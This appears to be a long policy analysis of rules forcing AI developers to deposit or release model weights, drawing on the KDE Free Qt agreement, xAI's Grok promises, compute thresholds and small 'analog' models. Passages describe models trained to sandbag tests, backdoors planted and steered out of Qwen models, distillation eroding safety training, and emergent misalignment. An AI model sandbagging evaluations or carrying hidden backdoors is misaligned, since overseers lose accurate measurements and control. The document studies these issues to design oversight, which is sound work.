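The KDE Free Qt Foundation, a small Norwegian foundation, has had the right to publish a commercial product, Qt, since 1998. Huawei's and TikTok's inspectors could read source code but had no such right. Qt is a toolkit that programmers use to build windows, menus and other parts of an application. KDE, a volunteer project that makes a free desktop for Linux computers, depends on Qt and wanted a guarantee that Qt's owner would never close it. Trolltech, the owner at the time, set up the foundation with KDE's legal association, KDE e.V.

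Qt's owner publishes a free edition under open-source licences and also sells the software under a commercial licence. FOSDEM's *Protecting against proprietary re-licensing with a community contract* traces this arrangement back to the 1990s. Under the strictest open-source licences, a company that distributes a program built with Qt must share that program's source code. Companies that don't want to do that buy the commercial licence.

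### The Qt agreement

Under the statutes of the KDE Free Qt Foundation (2013), KDE appoints two board members and Qt's owner appoints two. If the two sides tie, KDE's votes decide. The owner's members can't block a decision by staying away, because the board can call a second meeting that needs no quorum.

The *Software License Agreement* (2015) between the KDE Free Qt Foundation and The Qt Company, Qt's current owner, gives the foundation a permanent, irrevocable right to publish Qt under the BSD licence. That licence lets anyone reuse the code, even in closed products, if they keep the copyright notice. The foundation may use this right if twelve months pass without an important release of the free edition. It may also do so twelve months after the company releases a version of Qt without a free counterpart or publishes new code without a free licence. The foundation's board can also decide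 to publish at any time, but only unanimously, so the company's members on the board would have to agree.

The foundation must then give at least three months' notice, and it can't publish if the company fixes the problem in the meantime, so the real limit is about fifteen months. If a company released every free version in the fourteenth month, it would break the twelve-month limit each time, but the foundation could never publish.

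The foundation doesn't need to store secret code because its right covers free editions, code the company has already published and contributions from outsiders. It apparently could not publish a customers-only version that had never been public. Its threat is to release all the existing free code under BSD terms. Other companies could then build closed products on that code without paying, and The Qt Company would lose much of its income. A frontier developer that keeps its models secret has no public copy to relicense, so an AI custodian would need to hold the deposit itself.

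The agreement is stronger than ordinary escrow in several ways. The company can't stop a release by sending a letter of objection, as SourceFile's depositors could. It has accepted in advance that money would not make up for a breach, so the foundation can ask a court to order compliance. Disputes go to the Oslo City Court. Qt has passed from Trolltech to Nokia, then to Digia and The Qt Company, and each new owner agreed to the arrangement. KDE says the agreements would also survive a bankruptcy, though this hasn't been tested.

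The foundation is fragile. It has a founding capital of 200,000 Norwegian kroner and relies on Qt's owner to cover any further costs. KDE e.V.'s *Report of KDE Free Qt Working Group + Foundation* (2025) lists recovering access to the foundation's bank account among the year's work, done with help from the company's Oslo employees. Because the foundation depends on the company in these ways, it would struggle to pay for a long lawsuit against it. The company may also end the agreement if KDE stops using Qt or goes two years without an open-source release of its main software.

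### Waiting until the last day

The Qt Company's *Qt offering changes 2020* (2020) announced that long-term-support releases, which provide fixes for an older version, would go only to paying customers. The agreement allowed this as long as free versions followed within a year. In April, Schmidt-Wischhöfer, one of KDE's board members, warned in *Qt, Open Source and corona* (2020) that the company was considering holding back every release for twelve months. The company had cited the pandemic's effect on short-term revenue and would reconsider only if KDE made concessions elsewhere. KDE had been negotiating for the opposite, a duty to publish free versions immediately, so that its users would get security fixes sooner.

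The Qt Company's *Qt and Open Source* answered in a few lines that the online discussion did not reflect its "views or plans". It seems not to have carried out the wider plan, but it did restrict the long-term-support releases. On 5 January 2021, according to Turunen (2021), in *Commercial-only LTS phase starts*, the company closed the public Qt 5.15 code to most new changes and moved further fixes to a repository for customers. (Turunen also represents the company on the foundation's board.)

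The first of these versions, Qt 5.15.3, became free one day short of a year after customers received it. Phoronix's *Commercial-Only Qt 5.15.3 LTS Now Released As Open-Source* notes that the company had labelled the free version in its code records the previous November, months before publishing it. The delay therefore seems to have been a commercial choice. Customers were already using 5.15.8 by then, so everyone else received a version five updates behind.

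The company has kept to almost the same schedule since. It released Qt 6.8.4 to customers on 11 July 2025 (Sundqvist, 2025, *Qt 6.8.4 LTS Commercial released*) and released the free version on Friday 10 July 2026, the last working day before the deadline (Sundqvist, 2026, *Qt 6.8.4 Opensource released*). Qt 6.5.8 reached customers on 13 December 2024 (Sundqvist, 2024, *Qt 6.5.8 LTS Commercial released*) and everyone else on 15 December 2025, two days after the anniversary (Sundqvist, 2025, *Qt 6.5.8 Opensource released*). The three-month notice period made this breach harmless.

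KDE responded to the delay by maintaining its own collection of fixes for Qt 5.15. A KDE contributor said in the mailing-list thread *Commercial LTS Qt 5.15.4 released* that the project would have preferred to avoid the extra work. Most of the fixes came from the newer, public Qt 6, so the collection could lack fixes for problems that existed only in the old version.

The agreement has kept Qt open for twenty-eight years, even though, as far as is known, the foundation has never published anything. But the company has treated the longest permitted delay as the normal one. If a law allowed a frontier developer "up to twelve months", the developer would probably take all twelve.

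### Dated licences and xAI's promise

Some software companies write the delay into the licence. Under the Business Source License, created by the database company MariaDB, anyone can read the source code from the first day, but commercial use is restricted. Each version becomes open source on a date the company chooses, at most four years after publication. The Functional Source License, from the software company Sentry, bans only competing uses and turns into a permissive licence after two years. The change happens automatically, and the company can't revoke it for a version it has already published. These licences work because the code is public from the start and only the legal permission is delayed. They wouldn't protect algorithmic secrets, because rivals could read the training recipe immediately and learn from it without copying any code.

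xAI's promise to open its older Grok models has a delay but no such mechanism. The company published the weights of Grok 1 in March 2024, roughly four months after launch, as Futurism's *Just for Me* recounts, under a permissive licence. It released Grok 2's weights in August 2025, about a year after that model's launch. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, wrote at the time that Grok 3 would become open source "in about 6 months", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*.

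The terms for Grok 2 were more restrictive than those for Grok 1. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* describes a custom licence that allows free research and non-commercial use and requires commercial users to follow xAI's guidelines. The licence also bans using the model to develop or train other large AI models, so a competitor could run Grok 2 but not legally build on it. According to Linux Adictos' *xAI releases Grok 2.5 as open source*, the download was about 500 gigabytes and running the model required eight powerful graphics chips. Most individuals could not meet those requirements.

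The release was also incomplete. European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* found that xAI had published the finished weights but not the base weights (the model before its final training for conversation), information about the data, or the training code. Anyone with the hardware could use Grok 2 but could learn little about how xAI made it.

In February 2026, six months after the Grok 3 promise, someone asked Musk whether xAI would make the model openly available. He answered "Yes", according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). But that summer, It's FOSS's *X (Formerly Twitter) is Possibly Going Open Source* noted that the six-month window had closed in February "with nothing to show for it". It also says Musk's companies kept some other promises, including an update to the published code that ranks posts on X.

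Nobody outside xAI could enforce Musk's promise to release Grok, because no other party had a contract with xAI that it could take to court and no custodian held a copy to publish when the date passed. Musk made the promise in a social media post, with an approximate date and no agreed licence or list of files. The Qt Company meets its deadline to the day because it could lose much of its business if it were three months late, whereas xAI risked only some criticism.

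### Choosing the delay

The right delay depends partly on how quickly open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, catch up with closed ones. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, slightly more than its earlier estimate of three months. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a different index, put the gap at about two to three and a half months in mid-2026, down from nearly ten in December 2024.

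These figures may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers can tune a model for a public test, even unintentionally, so the private results probably better reflect how models handle unfamiliar work. A reasonable range for the lag is therefore four to nine months.

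Suppose a closed model leads the field at launch, and a rule later makes its developer publish everything. The table compares the old weights with the best open model at each date. It also compares the old recipe with a current one, using Epoch AI's estimate of sixfold annual progress.

| Delay after launch | Weights, if open models trail by 4 months | Weights, if they trail by 9 months | Compute the old recipe needs, compared with a current one |
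|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month ahead | 6 months ahead | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | 2 months behind | 3 months ahead | 2.4 times |
| 12 months | 8 months behind | 3 months behind | 6 times |
| 24 months | 20 months behind | 15 months behind | 36 times |

After a twelve-month delay, the limit in the Qt agreement, a released model would have no general abilities beyond those of models people can already download. Grok 2 was a year old when its weights were released, and OpenAI had published two newer open-weight models earlier that month, which made Grok 2 much less interesting. To give outsiders a better model than they already have, a rule would need a delay of perhaps three to six months. One proposal for small models uses a delay of only one to three months.

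A shorter delay makes the release more dangerous, because if competitors get the strongest downloadable model, criminals get it too. After twelve months the release is much safer but also less useful, because both groups can already find a model of that quality. Legislators could reduce this conflict by sending early releases only to selected beneficiaries, but those releases could leak, as Meta's did. The averages also don't reflect differences between skills. An old model might still be unusually good at breaking into computer systems after open models had overtaken it at everything else, so the custodian should test for dangerous abilities before publishing.

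A late release can still disclose something valuable, because an open model with the same test scores doesn't show how the closed developer achieved them. The sixfold figure is also an average over many techniques, some of which stay useful for years. A year-old recipe could reveal a method of selecting data that the developer still uses in its newest model. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers might gain a further advantage by training directly on feedback from their users. Publishing the weights would release the results of that training but wouldn't give competitors access to those users.

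Researchers can also use old weights to check what a developer said about a model's safety at launch, and customers can use them to keep running a version the developer has withdrawn. Neither use requires a state-of-the-art model, so weights released after a year or more still serve customers almost as well, and the safety checks are late but still informative. For instance, if researchers find a hidden loyalty in a retired model, they have good reason to look for it in later models trained on its output.

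The table would change if open developers stopped publishing. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes Kimi), Z AI and MiniMax have done much to narrow the gap. If they kept their next models closed, the best open model would stop improving, and a year-old American model might quickly become the best one available for download. A law with a fixed delay would then release far more capability than its drafters intended. The drafters could instead have the custodian release the weights once an open model matched them on private tests, or after two years at the latest. That would limit the danger of early release, but it would also rule out using the weights to help competitors catch up.

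### Ways to cheat the clock

The easiest way for a developer to postpone disclosure is to delay the start of the clock. Suppose a model finishes training in January, the company uses it internally from February, a few partners test it from June, and the public gets it in September. If the clock starts at public release, a twelve-month delay ends twenty months after training did. By then, a current recipe would need only about a twentieth of the compute to train an equally capable model. Long private phases already happen. Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* reports that two of Musk's other ventures had the model before the public. Even a time-lock puzzle, which keeps a file sealed until a computer has worked on it for a set time, needs an agreed starting date.

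The Qt agreement starts one clock when the company releases a version, even if only to customers, and another when it publishes unfinished code. It doesn't cover code that never leaves the company. That matters little for a toolkit, but the same limit in an AI rule would exclude internal models, as the Secure AI Act does. An AI rule should therefore start the clock when training ends, or when staff first use the model for ordinary work, and require the deposit then. Early deposit would also stop a developer from deleting an old model before its release date.

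Product names are also an unreliable way to identify which model must be released. Musk announced the August 2025 release as Grok 2.5, but the files on Hugging Face were named Grok 2, and outsiders had no official list to check which model the promise covered. Under a rule that tracked product names, a developer could update its model every two months, call each update a new product and argue that the waiting period had restarted. It could also give several models of different sizes the same name and publish only the smallest.

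The Qt agreement covers renaming. If the company moves a function into another package, or replaces it with something substantially equivalent, the new package becomes part of Qt. The definition of Qt still needs attention, and in 2025 KDE e.V. listed more talks about "what is Qt and what is not" among its plans. For AI models, the custodian could record a fingerprint and a date for every set of weights that staff or customers use. Each file would then be due for release on its own date, even if the developer had renamed or replaced it. Constant updates would not delay the release of old files, though the developer would have more files to deposit.

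A rule must also define what the developer has to release, or the developer will probably release only the finished weights, as happened with Grok 2. The Qt agreement defines Qt as all the source code and documentation, and everything else needed to build, install, run and modify the software, including the scripts. An equivalent definition for a model would cover everything needed to run or retrain it, plus the base weights and the records of the training run. A developer could still publish all of this on time under a licence that banned competitors from using it, so the statute would also have to set the licence, as the Qt agreement does by attaching the full text.

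## Release triggers based on training compute

A legislature could tie the release of a deposit to technical progress instead of a fixed date, which arrives whether AI has advanced quickly or hardly at all. For example, the custodian could open a deposit once a competitor could train an equally capable model for less than $10 million, or once the largest new training run used ten times as many operations as the deposited model. Training compute is the release trigger in both examples. It can also be a coverage trigger, as in a rule that developers must deposit any model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

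Legislators have used compute thresholds only to determine which developers have reporting and safety duties. Those duties do not include depositing anything, and compute-based release is still only a design.

### How to estimate training compute

A developer can estimate its training compute from the size of the model and the amount of training data. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the chips perform about six operations per weight, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weight. Training a network with 400 billion weights on 40 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9.6 × 10^25 operations. Many recent models use only part of the network for each token, so the estimate for those models counts only the weights in use.

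The other method is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run, as in the earlier retraining example. An auditor with access to the datacentre's records can use one method to check the other.

In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025) argue that training compute is useful to regulators because it is objective, developers can estimate it before training, and authorities can verify it afterwards. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies. But compute is an imprecise guide to how harmful a model may be, so they recommend using a threshold to identify models for closer scrutiny, with a procedure for updating the threshold.

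Outsiders usually have to guess at the inputs to training compute estimates. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, had estimated that Anthropic used 3 × 10^26 operations for the initial training of its Opus 4 models. Nesov cut the estimate to about a quarter in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post about figures that Anthropic had just published.

### Thresholds in laws and bills

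| Measure | Threshold in operations | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25, for the presumption of systemic risk | In force |
| California's SB 1047 | More than 10^26, at a cost above $100 million | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | In force since January 2026 |

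Executive Order 14110 required developers of models above its compute threshold to report to the federal government. SB 53 requires safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, and places the heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

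The 10^26 threshold now looks too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. backslashN points out that this count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably took more than 10^26.

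A deposit rule with a 10^26 threshold would therefore miss most of a leading developer's recent models. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that existing rules' reliance on this threshold had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) also reports that SB 53 did not apply to the incident. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, has since asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

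Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. That makes the proposal more credible than a request to regulate other companies, although a large company may also find compliance easier than a smaller one.

Other researchers worry that a fixed threshold will cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI likewise concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. The threshold would need to rise as computing gets cheaper but fall as algorithms improve, so no single number will stay right for long. Applying a 10^25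 threshold only to large companies would reduce the number of models covered, because most of the extra models would presumably come from smaller developers.

### When a deposit would open

Epoch AI's figure of a sixfold annual improvement in efficiency gives a rough date for a compute-based release. If a model took 10^26 operations to train, matching it after *t* years would take 10^26 ÷ 6^*t* operations. The requirement would fall tenfold in log 10 ÷ log 6, or about 1.3 years, and a hundredfold in about 2.6 years. If efficiency improves only threefold a year, these periods lengthen to about 2.1 and 4.2 years.

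The table assumes that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent.

| Operations needed to match the model | Cost of the final training run | Wait at sixfold a year | Wait at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | $139 million | None | None |
| 10^25 | $14 million | 1.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 10^24 | $1.4 million | 2.6 years | 4.2 years |

With a release trigger of $10 million, the deposit would open after about 1.5 years at sixfold annual progress and 2.4 years at threefold. Cheaper chips would shorten both periods. CNAS, a Washington think tank, projected earlier that better algorithms and hardware together would cut the cost of a given capability about a thousandfold in five years. That is roughly fourfold a year and would open the deposit after 1.9 years.

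If the statute wrote one of these rates into a formula, anyone could calculate the release date on the day of deposit, so the trigger would be equivalent to a fixed calendar delay. The trigger can respond to actual progress only if someone keeps measuring how much compute a given capability takes, and developers treat that information as a trade secret.

The statute would also have to specify whose training methods the custodian should use in its calculation. Epoch AI's figure is an average across the field, but some developers may be a year or more behind the leader. If the custodian used the leader's secret methods, the deposit might open more than a year before an ordinary competitor could match the model for $10 million. Using published methods would delay the release until it added less danger and less benefit. The custodian would be well placed to measure the difference, because it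 would hold training recipes from several companies.

Small training runs may also gain less from new techniques than large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which one technique makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. If recent improvements were worth only half as much at 10^24 operations as at 10^26, the 2.6-year wait in the table would become about three years. A formula based on frontier efficiency could therefore trigger a model's release before anyone could reproduce it at the stated price.

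A trigger based on the size of later training runs needs no estimate of efficiency, but it might never open a deposit because, as Kaplan's disclosure shows, capabilities can advance a long way without larger runs. Suppose a deposit of a 10^26 model opens when a company uses 10^27 operations in one run. If the leading developers kept improving their methods but stayed at 9 × 10^26, the deposited model could be badly out of date and still sealed. The companies able to train above 10^27 would mostly be the ones with deposits to protect, so they would have a reason to stay just below the threshold.

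A regulator could count "effective" compute instead, multiplying the operations in each new run by the improvement in efficiency since the deposit. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, a run of 10^26 operations would count as ten times the original run after 1.3 years, triggering the deposit's release. But this calculation depends on the disputed efficiency figure that the trigger was supposed to avoid.

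### How developers could manipulate the count

A developer that wants to avoid a coverage trigger has a reason to report too few training operations. Once the rule covers its model, a release trigger can give it a reason to report too many. If the custodian calculates the cost of matching the model from the developer's own figure, reporting 3 × 10^26 operations instead of 10^26 would postpone release by about seven months, assuming sixfold annual progress. An auditor would therefore have to check for both underreporting and overreporting.

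A developer could stay below a threshold by splitting the training into stages. For example, it could use 6 × 10^25 operations to train a base model, 3 × 10^25 to continue its training on new data, and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, but each stage is well below the threshold. The developer could also give each stage to a different subsidiary or call each result a new model. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably already continue training from earlier versions, so a regulator couldn't treat every staged run as evasion.

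SB 1047 included a provision aimed at part of this problem. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the final text counted a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A developer could still have avoided this rule by making several smaller changes in succession.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Suppose the developer spends 5 × 10^26 operations training a model it never releases, then 2 × 10^25 distilling it into a smaller one. The small model may acquire much of the large one's ability and still fall below a 10^26 threshold. A deposit rule that applied only to released models above that threshold would miss both. If the rule also covered internal models, the custodian would receive the large model but not the one customers use.

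Synthetic data, meaning training material written by another model, can keep compute out of the recorded training total in the same way. Writing a token takes about two operations per active weight, so a model with 100 billion active weights would use 10^25 operations to write 50 trillion tokens. A developer could record this as ordinary use of an existing model, or pay another company to do the work. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that an outside company could generate synthetic data or run reinforcement learning exercises and send back the graded results. The group would ban developers from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data, which would also rule out many harmless uses.

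Leaving reinforcement learning out of the count of training compute would be a serious mistake. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, despite having almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had similar losses, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. These comparisons show that a model can improve greatly after pretraining, the stage people usually associate with a large training run, though they don't show how many operations the extra training took.

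A developer can also shift compute from training to inference, the running of a finished model. A model that reasons for longer, or writes many answers and chooses the best, may solve problems it would get wrong if it answered quickly. This doesn't add to training compute, so a developer could keep a model below the threshold and make up some of the difference in capability by using more compute on each question.

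Inference also complicates release. A competitor's model might take only 10^25 operations to train but need a hundred times as much compute per answer to match the deposited model. It would be misleading to say that anyone could now reproduce the deposited model with little compute. A release trigger therefore needs a limit on compute per answer for the comparison, and developers would argue about where to set it.

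### Counting every stage

The obvious response to split training runs is to add up their compute. SB 53 already counts compute from fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial changes towards its threshold. A recital to the EU AI Act goes further, counting synthetic data generation and other work done before deployment to improve a model.

Cumulative accounting works well for a single chain of training stages in one company but less well when models share ancestors. If a developer uses one large model to train ten small ones, a regulator could count all of the large model's training compute toward each small model. All ten would then exceed the threshold, even if some were weak models for narrow tasks. Dividing that compute by ten would let the developer lower each model's total by making more models. The problem is worse when a small company trains on answers from somebody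 else's model, because it can't know how much compute that model took.

Full accounting also does not count compute used for inference after release, and it requires developers to keep records of past work that nobody labelled at the time. These are reasons to define the count carefully, but a rule that counts only the main training run would be much easier to evade.

### Covering the whole company

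Covering companies instead of models makes most of these tricks less useful. California's SB 27, a bill introduced in December 2026, would limit how large developers use compute for AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), whose group has advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that it would cover a company that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past year and had trained at least one model above 10^25 operations. A deposit rule could use the same definition and require such a company to deposit every important model, however much compute was used to train it. California's government favours still wider coverage for its safety rules, with baseline standards for all AI companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

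A custodian would still have to know which models exist. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company keep a database of all its computing work, recording each job's chip-hours and details such as the type of work, user, model and data. An auditor could use the database to find undeclared training runs. Dean and Larsen designed the proposal to limit AI research, but the same records would help with deposits.

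Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, and estimate that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%. A company running 500,000 chips at the speed assumed in the table would perform about 6.3 × 10^27 operations a year. Even a 6% error would then be about 3.8 × 10^26 operations, enough to hide almost four training runs of 10^26 operations each.

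A company could also avoid the trigger by describing model development as safety research or product testing. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather classify harmless work as capabilities research than let real capabilities research go uncounted. An equivalent deposit rule would cover any set of weights whose training used more than a small amount of compute, though this would fill the custodian's storage with failed experiments.

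Company-level coverage would also miss a small team that trained a powerful model cheaply, which becomes more likely as efficiency improves. And it can't serve as a release trigger, because a company's total spending is a poor measure of how dangerous or outdated one of its models is.

### Measuring capability directly

A legislature could base the trigger on what models can do instead of on operation counts, as the Secure AI Act does for coverage. The best-known general measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's version, explains that the method estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together, somewhat like a method for comparing students who sat different exams. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. A deposit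 could open once the best model scored 14 points higher than the deposited one. At the recent rate, that would take about a year, or longer if progress slowed.

A trigger based on a capability index would count gains from reinforcement learning and better algorithms that training compute doesn't capture, but the scores are imprecise. Epoch AI gives o3 a score of 147, with a 90% confidence interval from 145.3 to 148.5. That interval spans nearly three months of progress at the frontier. Anthropic's version of the index uses different tests and settings and gives the same model 149, just outside the interval. If a score one or two points lower would let a developer keep a valuable secret, the developer would contest every choice the custodian made.

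Epoch AI notes that most AI benchmarks stop distinguishing between the best models within years or even months. The custodian would therefore also need a steady supply of harder private tests, and its choice of tests would affect the release date.

Developers might also train a model to underperform on tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks and searching the company's research records for signs of it. A custodian that held the weights could do the further training itself. But it would need the same access to the newest models for a frontier-based release trigger, because a developer could keep old deposits sealed by making its latest model look weaker than it was.

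Pretraining loss is a simpler measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan is open to using the measure but warns that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Companies also calculate loss on different datasets, so their figures are not comparable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could surely build a very capable model without using the letter Z. Such a model would presumably do badly at predicting ordinary text, so it would look weaker than it was.

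The most practical capability trigger for release, suggested earlier as an alternative to a fixed delay, is to open the deposit once an open-weight model matches the deposited model on private tests. Both models would need the same spending limit per answer. The custodian would not need to know how many operations either developer had used, and the depositor could not keep the deposit sealed by making its own newest model look weak.

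A compute threshold can still decide which models must be deposited, because the duty to deposit has to start before an outsider has tested anything. *Training Compute Thresholds (2024)* advises regulators to update compute thresholds and combine them with other measures. A threshold of 10^25 operations, counted across all stages of training and applied only to companies above a certain size, would follow that advice. It would sometimes require deposits of unremarkable models, but these cost little to store.

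## A mandate to release small versions of frontier models

A rule could also let a developer keep its frontier model secret but require it to publish a much smaller version. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose such a rule in *Position*, a paper from the AI company Martian, and call the small model an "analog".

The rule would apply to any developer that releases a frontier model, as defined in existing laws and guidance. Within one to three months of deployment, the developer would have to publish an analog with 0.5% to 5% as many weights. The analog would have to closely match the frontier model's architecture, train on the same data with the same objectives, and finish training by distillation from the frontier model. The developer would publish the weights under a permissive licence, along with a general description of the data and either the training scripts or enough documentation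 to reproduce the analog.

The public would receive the analog directly, so the scheme has no custodian. Developers would have to release the analog within a short, fixed time after deploying the original model, so a model used only inside the company would never need one. Regulators could fine a developer, suspend its future releases or publish a notice of non-compliance. In the United States, Upadhyay and colleagues would rely on export control law. That law restricts who may receive a technology, so Congress would probably have to add a power to compel publication.

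Outside researchers would use the analog to look for faults and develop remedies, which the developer could then apply to the frontier model. Researchers can already do this work on open-weight models like Llama, so the mandate is worthwhile only if an analog resembles the frontier model more closely than those models do.

### How distillation works

In distillation, researchers call the large model the teacher and the small one the student. *JetMoE* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple version in which the teacher answers a set of prompts and training makes the student more likely to give those answers.

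A richer version trains the student on the teacher's probabilities. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 90% and Sydney 8%. The written answer contains only "Canberra", but the probabilities also show that "Sydney" is a far more plausible mistake than "Tuesday". DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a variation in which the company trains separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trains a single student on answers it writes itself, adjusting its probabilities towards those of the specialists.

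Students can lose safety training during distillation. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless data generally made students more likely to comply with harmful requests. For one student, the success rate of such requests rose by 35 percentage points on one test. The size of the effect depended on the text format used in training. An honest developer could therefore produce an analog that behaves less safely than its parent.

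### Steering a large model with a small one

Most of the evidence that safety methods carry over between models of different sizes comes from steering vectors. As a model processes text, it computes lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list that researchers add to the activations to make a behaviour more or less likely. Because activation lists differ in length between models of different sizes, researchers must translate a vector from one model to another.

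Narmeen Oozeer, who co-wrote the mandate proposal, led one of the two studies it relies on most. According to Upadhyay and colleagues, Oozeer's team planted a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights and found a vector that almost eliminated it. A small neural network then translated the vector for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights and a Llama model with 3 billion. The translated vectors cut the trigger's success rate in both models from about 100% to under 5%. Across seven behaviours, translated vectors typically came within 5–10% of vectors made in the larger model.

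Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, used a simpler translation. A language model stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. The researchers used 100,000 tokens to calculate the matrix *A* that best converts the small model's lists into the large model's. To steer the large model, they added *αAv* to its activations, where *v* is the small model's vector and *α* sets the strength. Vectors from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion weights worked on one with 8 billion, in most cases with much the same effect as the larger model's own vectors. They tested whether the model chose the multiple-choice answer that showed the behaviour. Such a choice is easier to influence than a long piece of work.

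The position paper also cites this study for similarities between models of up to 70 billion weights. But at that size, Lee and colleagues compared only the token lists and did no steering. Google's Gemma 2 models showed much less similarity to one another.

More recently, *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on unsafe tool calls, such as a request to reject job applicants from poor neighbourhoods. A vector from a Llama model with 8 billion weights reduced such calls by 35 percentage points in one with 70 billion. The reduction was only 8 points in a Ministral model with 14 billion weights. The Llama reduction ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on which AI model judged the responses. When the researchers tried to make the 70-billion-weight model less safe, a vector built from shuffled labels worked better than the real one, so some of the effect may have little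 to do with what the small model had learned about safety.

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) translated a vector from a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights to one with 235 billion. The translated vector shortened the large model's output on mathematics problems by 35% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 5.6 points. The vector controlled how often the model rechecked its work, which is not a safety behaviour. Vitenko also tested whether a tool that describes the small model's activations in words could describe those of models with 8 and 30 billion weights. The descriptions mostly reflected the text the model was processing and gave only a weak signal of what the larger model would do next.

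| Study | Small model to large (billions of weights) | Relative size | Result in the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oozeer and colleagues | 0.5 to 3 | 17% | Backdoor success fell from about 100% to under 5% |
| Lee and colleagues | 1 to 8 | 13% | Usually similar to the model's own vector |
| Bonás and colleagues | 8 to 70 | 11% | 35 points fewer unsafe tool calls |
| Vitenko | 1.7 to 235 | 0.7% | 35% shorter output |

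Only Vitenko's small model falls within the mandate's range of 0.5% to 5%. All four methods also need access to the large model's internals. An outsider who found a promising vector in an analog would have to ask the developer to try it on the parent, and the mandate does not require the developer to agree.

### Problems that appear only in large models

Researchers might find nothing wrong with an analog because it is too small to have its parent's problem. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, starts behaving badly on unrelated questions. Of 12 open-weight models, only two showed the effect consistently, one with 235 billion weights and the other with 671 billion. A small analog of either would probably have looked fine. The threshold depends on the training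 data, though. The paper cites earlier work on medical data in which a model with 32 billion weights showed the effect often and one with 8 billion showed it much less.

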